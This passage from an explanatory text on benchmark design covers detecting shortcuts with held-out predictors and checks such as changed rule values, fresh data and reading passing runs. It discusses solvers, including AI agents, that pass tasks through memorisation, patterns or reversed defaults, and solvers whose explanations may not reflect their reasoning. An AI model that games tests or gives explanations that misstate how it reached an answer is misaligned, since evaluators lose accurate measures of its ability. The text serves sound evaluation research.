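Control cases check for one pattern that the designer already suspects. To look for others, the designer can train a simple predictor on part of the benchmark and test it on the rest.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, apply this method to benchmarks about images and videos. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text of four parts with the correct answers, and test it on the fifth. They do this five times, testing on a different part each time, so the model answers every question without having trained on it. It never sees an image, so it can't do the task as intended.

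They compare the model's scores before and after this training. The score after training includes whatever the model already knew, and the difference between the two comes from patterns it learned from the other questions.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
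| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The gains are calculated from unrounded scores. The two benchmarks at the top build their questions from templates, which makes patterns easy to learn. In VSI-Bench, for example, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. MMMU has almost no gain, yet OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. The model probably relied on what it had learned in training, so a benchmark can pass this test and still be easy to solve in another way.

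A much simpler predictor can also find patterns. TurnTrout (2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that, without seeing the questions, a simple decision procedure could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The benchmark's developers responded with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer, which they kept similar in format and length where possible. They noted in their announcement, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, that models in 2021 and 2022 didn't seem to rely much on such tricks, though newer ones might.

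A solver could still score well on the new version without knowing the facts, because its correct and incorrect answers tend to be worded differently. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on six features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked out the correct answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. About 25% of the correct answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the incorrect ones. A negation is often a sensible reply to a misconception, so the people who wrote the answers didn't necessarily make a mistake.

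Namjoo and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a trained language model scored 83% on this version without seeing the questions. The six features had missed many of the patterns that a stronger predictor could find, so a low score from a simple predictor is weak evidence that a benchmark has no such patterns.

The project page for *Judging by the Cover* describes 131 questions where the false answer has the features that usually mark a true one. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA got 26.7% of them right, well below chance. These questions work like controls, because a solver that relies on the usual pattern gets them wrong.

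### Using a predictor on negatives and controls

For a knowledge benchmark, the predictor should get each case's instruction and files, but not the artefact, and predict whether the case is a negative or a control. If every case is a negative, it can be right every time by always answering "negative", just as the solver described earlier can succeed by always reversing the default. If half the cases are controls and the predictor does much better than 50%, something in the instructions or files reveals which cases are controls.

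The designer must keep all the cases about one rule in the same part of the split. Otherwise, the predictor could learn from other cases that credit notes dated 1 to 3 April are negatives and later ones are controls, and so learn the rule itself, which an ordinary solver has no chance to do. Brown and colleagues had a similar concern about questions on the same scene. When they kept each scene in one part, the score of a second, simpler predictor fell from 43.0 to 38.8 on VSI-Bench, while the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

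Keeping matched negatives and controls together also keeps the training and test parts balanced. Otherwise, a split that puts more negatives in the training part leaves more controls for testing. A predictor that has found no clue may then guess whichever kind was more common in training and score below 50%.

Shortcuts are hard to detect in a knowledge benchmark mainly because it has few cases. The smallest set that Brown and colleagues test has 847 questions, while a set of negatives may have only a few dozen. Suppose a designer has 30 negatives and 30 controls, and a clue lets a predictor guess correctly 60% of the time. A predictor without the clue would get 37 or more of the 60 right about one time in twenty, so the designer uses 37 as the threshold for suspicion. The predictor with the clue would reach that threshold slightly less than half the time. With 847 cases, the designer would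 almost certainly detect the clue.

With only 60 cases, a large model can also memorise accidental details of the cases it is trained on. It is safer for the designer to choose a short list of features in advance, such as the length of the instruction, the number of files, and whether certain words appear. If the designer tries hundreds of features, some will seem to work by chance.

A predictor is also better at showing that a pattern exists than at choosing which cases to delete. Brown and colleagues used two predictors to select VSI-Bench questions for removal, and one selected 200 questions while the other selected 1,000. Only 68 questions were on both lists, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The predictors ranked the questions by different scores, which may explain part of the disagreement.

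Deleting cases can also shrink a benchmark considerably. Namjoo and colleagues had to remove 314 of 790 pairs to bring the accuracy of their six features down to 52.2%. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written filters, and they warn that removing questions can create new patterns. With 60 cases, it makes more sense to find the clue and rewrite the cases that contain it.

### What each remedy would catch

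Four other checks can find shortcuts that survive the admission tests, and each is good at catching different ones.

The designer can change the rule's values, for example from three days to four. Unlike in the wrong-values control, the hidden tests and the reference solution change along with the artefact, so an informed solver should still pass. A solver that remembers the published rule will apply the three-day limit and fail, provided the data include a credit note dated the fourth. This check doesn't detect a solver that always reverses the default, because the default is wrong under both rules.

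Testing with new data under the same rule detects a solver that has memorised the expected totals. It also detects imitation of the worked example if the new data include credit notes from later in the month, but it doesn't detect a solver that remembers the rule. Tian and colleagues recommend generating new versions of tasks to reduce memorisation in future training sets. They also suggest adding a random string to the files, so that finding it in a model's training data or output shows that the files have leaked.

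Reading the passing runs can show how a solver got its answer. Han and colleagues grade the record of each run and give no credit for skill use unless the agent opened the skill document. Kimi-K2.6 in Claude Code scores only 0.190 out of 1 on this measure, largely because it usually didn't open the document. But opening the document doesn't prove that the agent used it, because an agent may read the rule and then do what it would have done anyway.

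A submitted program gives better evidence than a single decision because the designer can read the code. If the invoice function checks the day of the month and the type of document, it applies the rule. If it subtracts a month from every credit note, it uses the imitation shortcut. For a single decision, the designer has to rely on the solver's explanation, which may not describe how the solver reached the answer.

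Held-out solvers, which played no part in selecting the cases, can find shortcuts that the other solvers missed. Their scores also avoid the selection bias in the original solvers' scores. Feng and colleagues mention SWAG, a set of multiple-choice questions whose wrong answers were chosen to fool a group of simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger language model, then solved it easily. Tian and colleagues list held-out solvers among their next steps. They expect tasks with private conventions to resist solvers that check and correct their own work, because nothing in the task reveals the convention. Their expectation is plausible but untested, and it depends on a leak audit that can miss indirect clues.

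| Shortcut | Changed rule values | Fresh data, same rule | Reading passing runs | Held-out solvers without the artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the published rule | Yes | No | Sometimes | If they remember it too |
| Remembers the expected totals | If the new rule changes the totals | Yes | Often | If they remember them too |
| Imitates the worked example | No | If there are later credit notes | Yes, in a program | No |
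| Loads the settings profile named in the artefact | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Always reverses the default | No | If some cases become controls | Sometimes | If they discover the pattern |
| Infers the rule from old figures in the files | If the old figures stay the same | No | Yes | If they are good enough to infer it |

None of the four checks catches every shortcut. Fresh data that include controls are a good start because they take little work and catch several shortcuts at once. Changing the values is most useful after publication, when the rule may be in later models' training data. Reading is slow, but the designer can limit it to passes without the artefact and a sample of those with it.

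### When inference is the skill

More testing can't settle whether the shortcut in the last row of the table should count as cheating. Suppose a solver without the artefact works out the three-day rule from last year's figures and applies it correctly. Many people would call this excellent work, and it would be odd for a benchmark to treat it as cheating.

*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) is designed to reward this kind of inference, testing whether agents meet requirements that users don't mention. In one scenario, a user asks for help with captions during a lecture. Most agents change the settings on the phone without checking whether the content is playing on another device. The benchmark's failure analysis covers only cases where the agent could have discovered the missing information through documented actions, so an agent that looks around and infers what the user needs is doing what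 the benchmark measures.

Whether working out a rule from old invoices counts as a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure, as with the discoverable conventions in ExpertCrowd-SWE. It is a shortcut if the benchmark tests whether an agent remembers the rule from an earlier session, because an agent with no memory could also work it out. But the old invoices are legitimate evidence if the benchmark tests bookkeeping.

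Whether using a clue is a shortcut also depends on where the clue comes from. A bookkeeper at a real firm would have last year's accounts, but she would not receive only tasks in which the obvious answer is wrong. That pattern exists only because someone built a benchmark, so using it as a clue is a shortcut whatever the benchmark is meant to measure.

The figures must also determine the limit before the designer can fairly expect a careful solver to find it. If last year's credit notes are all dated the first or the fifteenth of a month, a solver that settles on a three-day limit has partly guessed.

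A designer who wants to measure both memory and inference can make two versions of the case, with and without last year's accounts. Solvers attempt both versions without the artefact. If they pass only the version with the accounts, the difference measures inference from the files. The version without the accounts can then be the negative case in a memory test, if its uninformed pass rate stays near zero.
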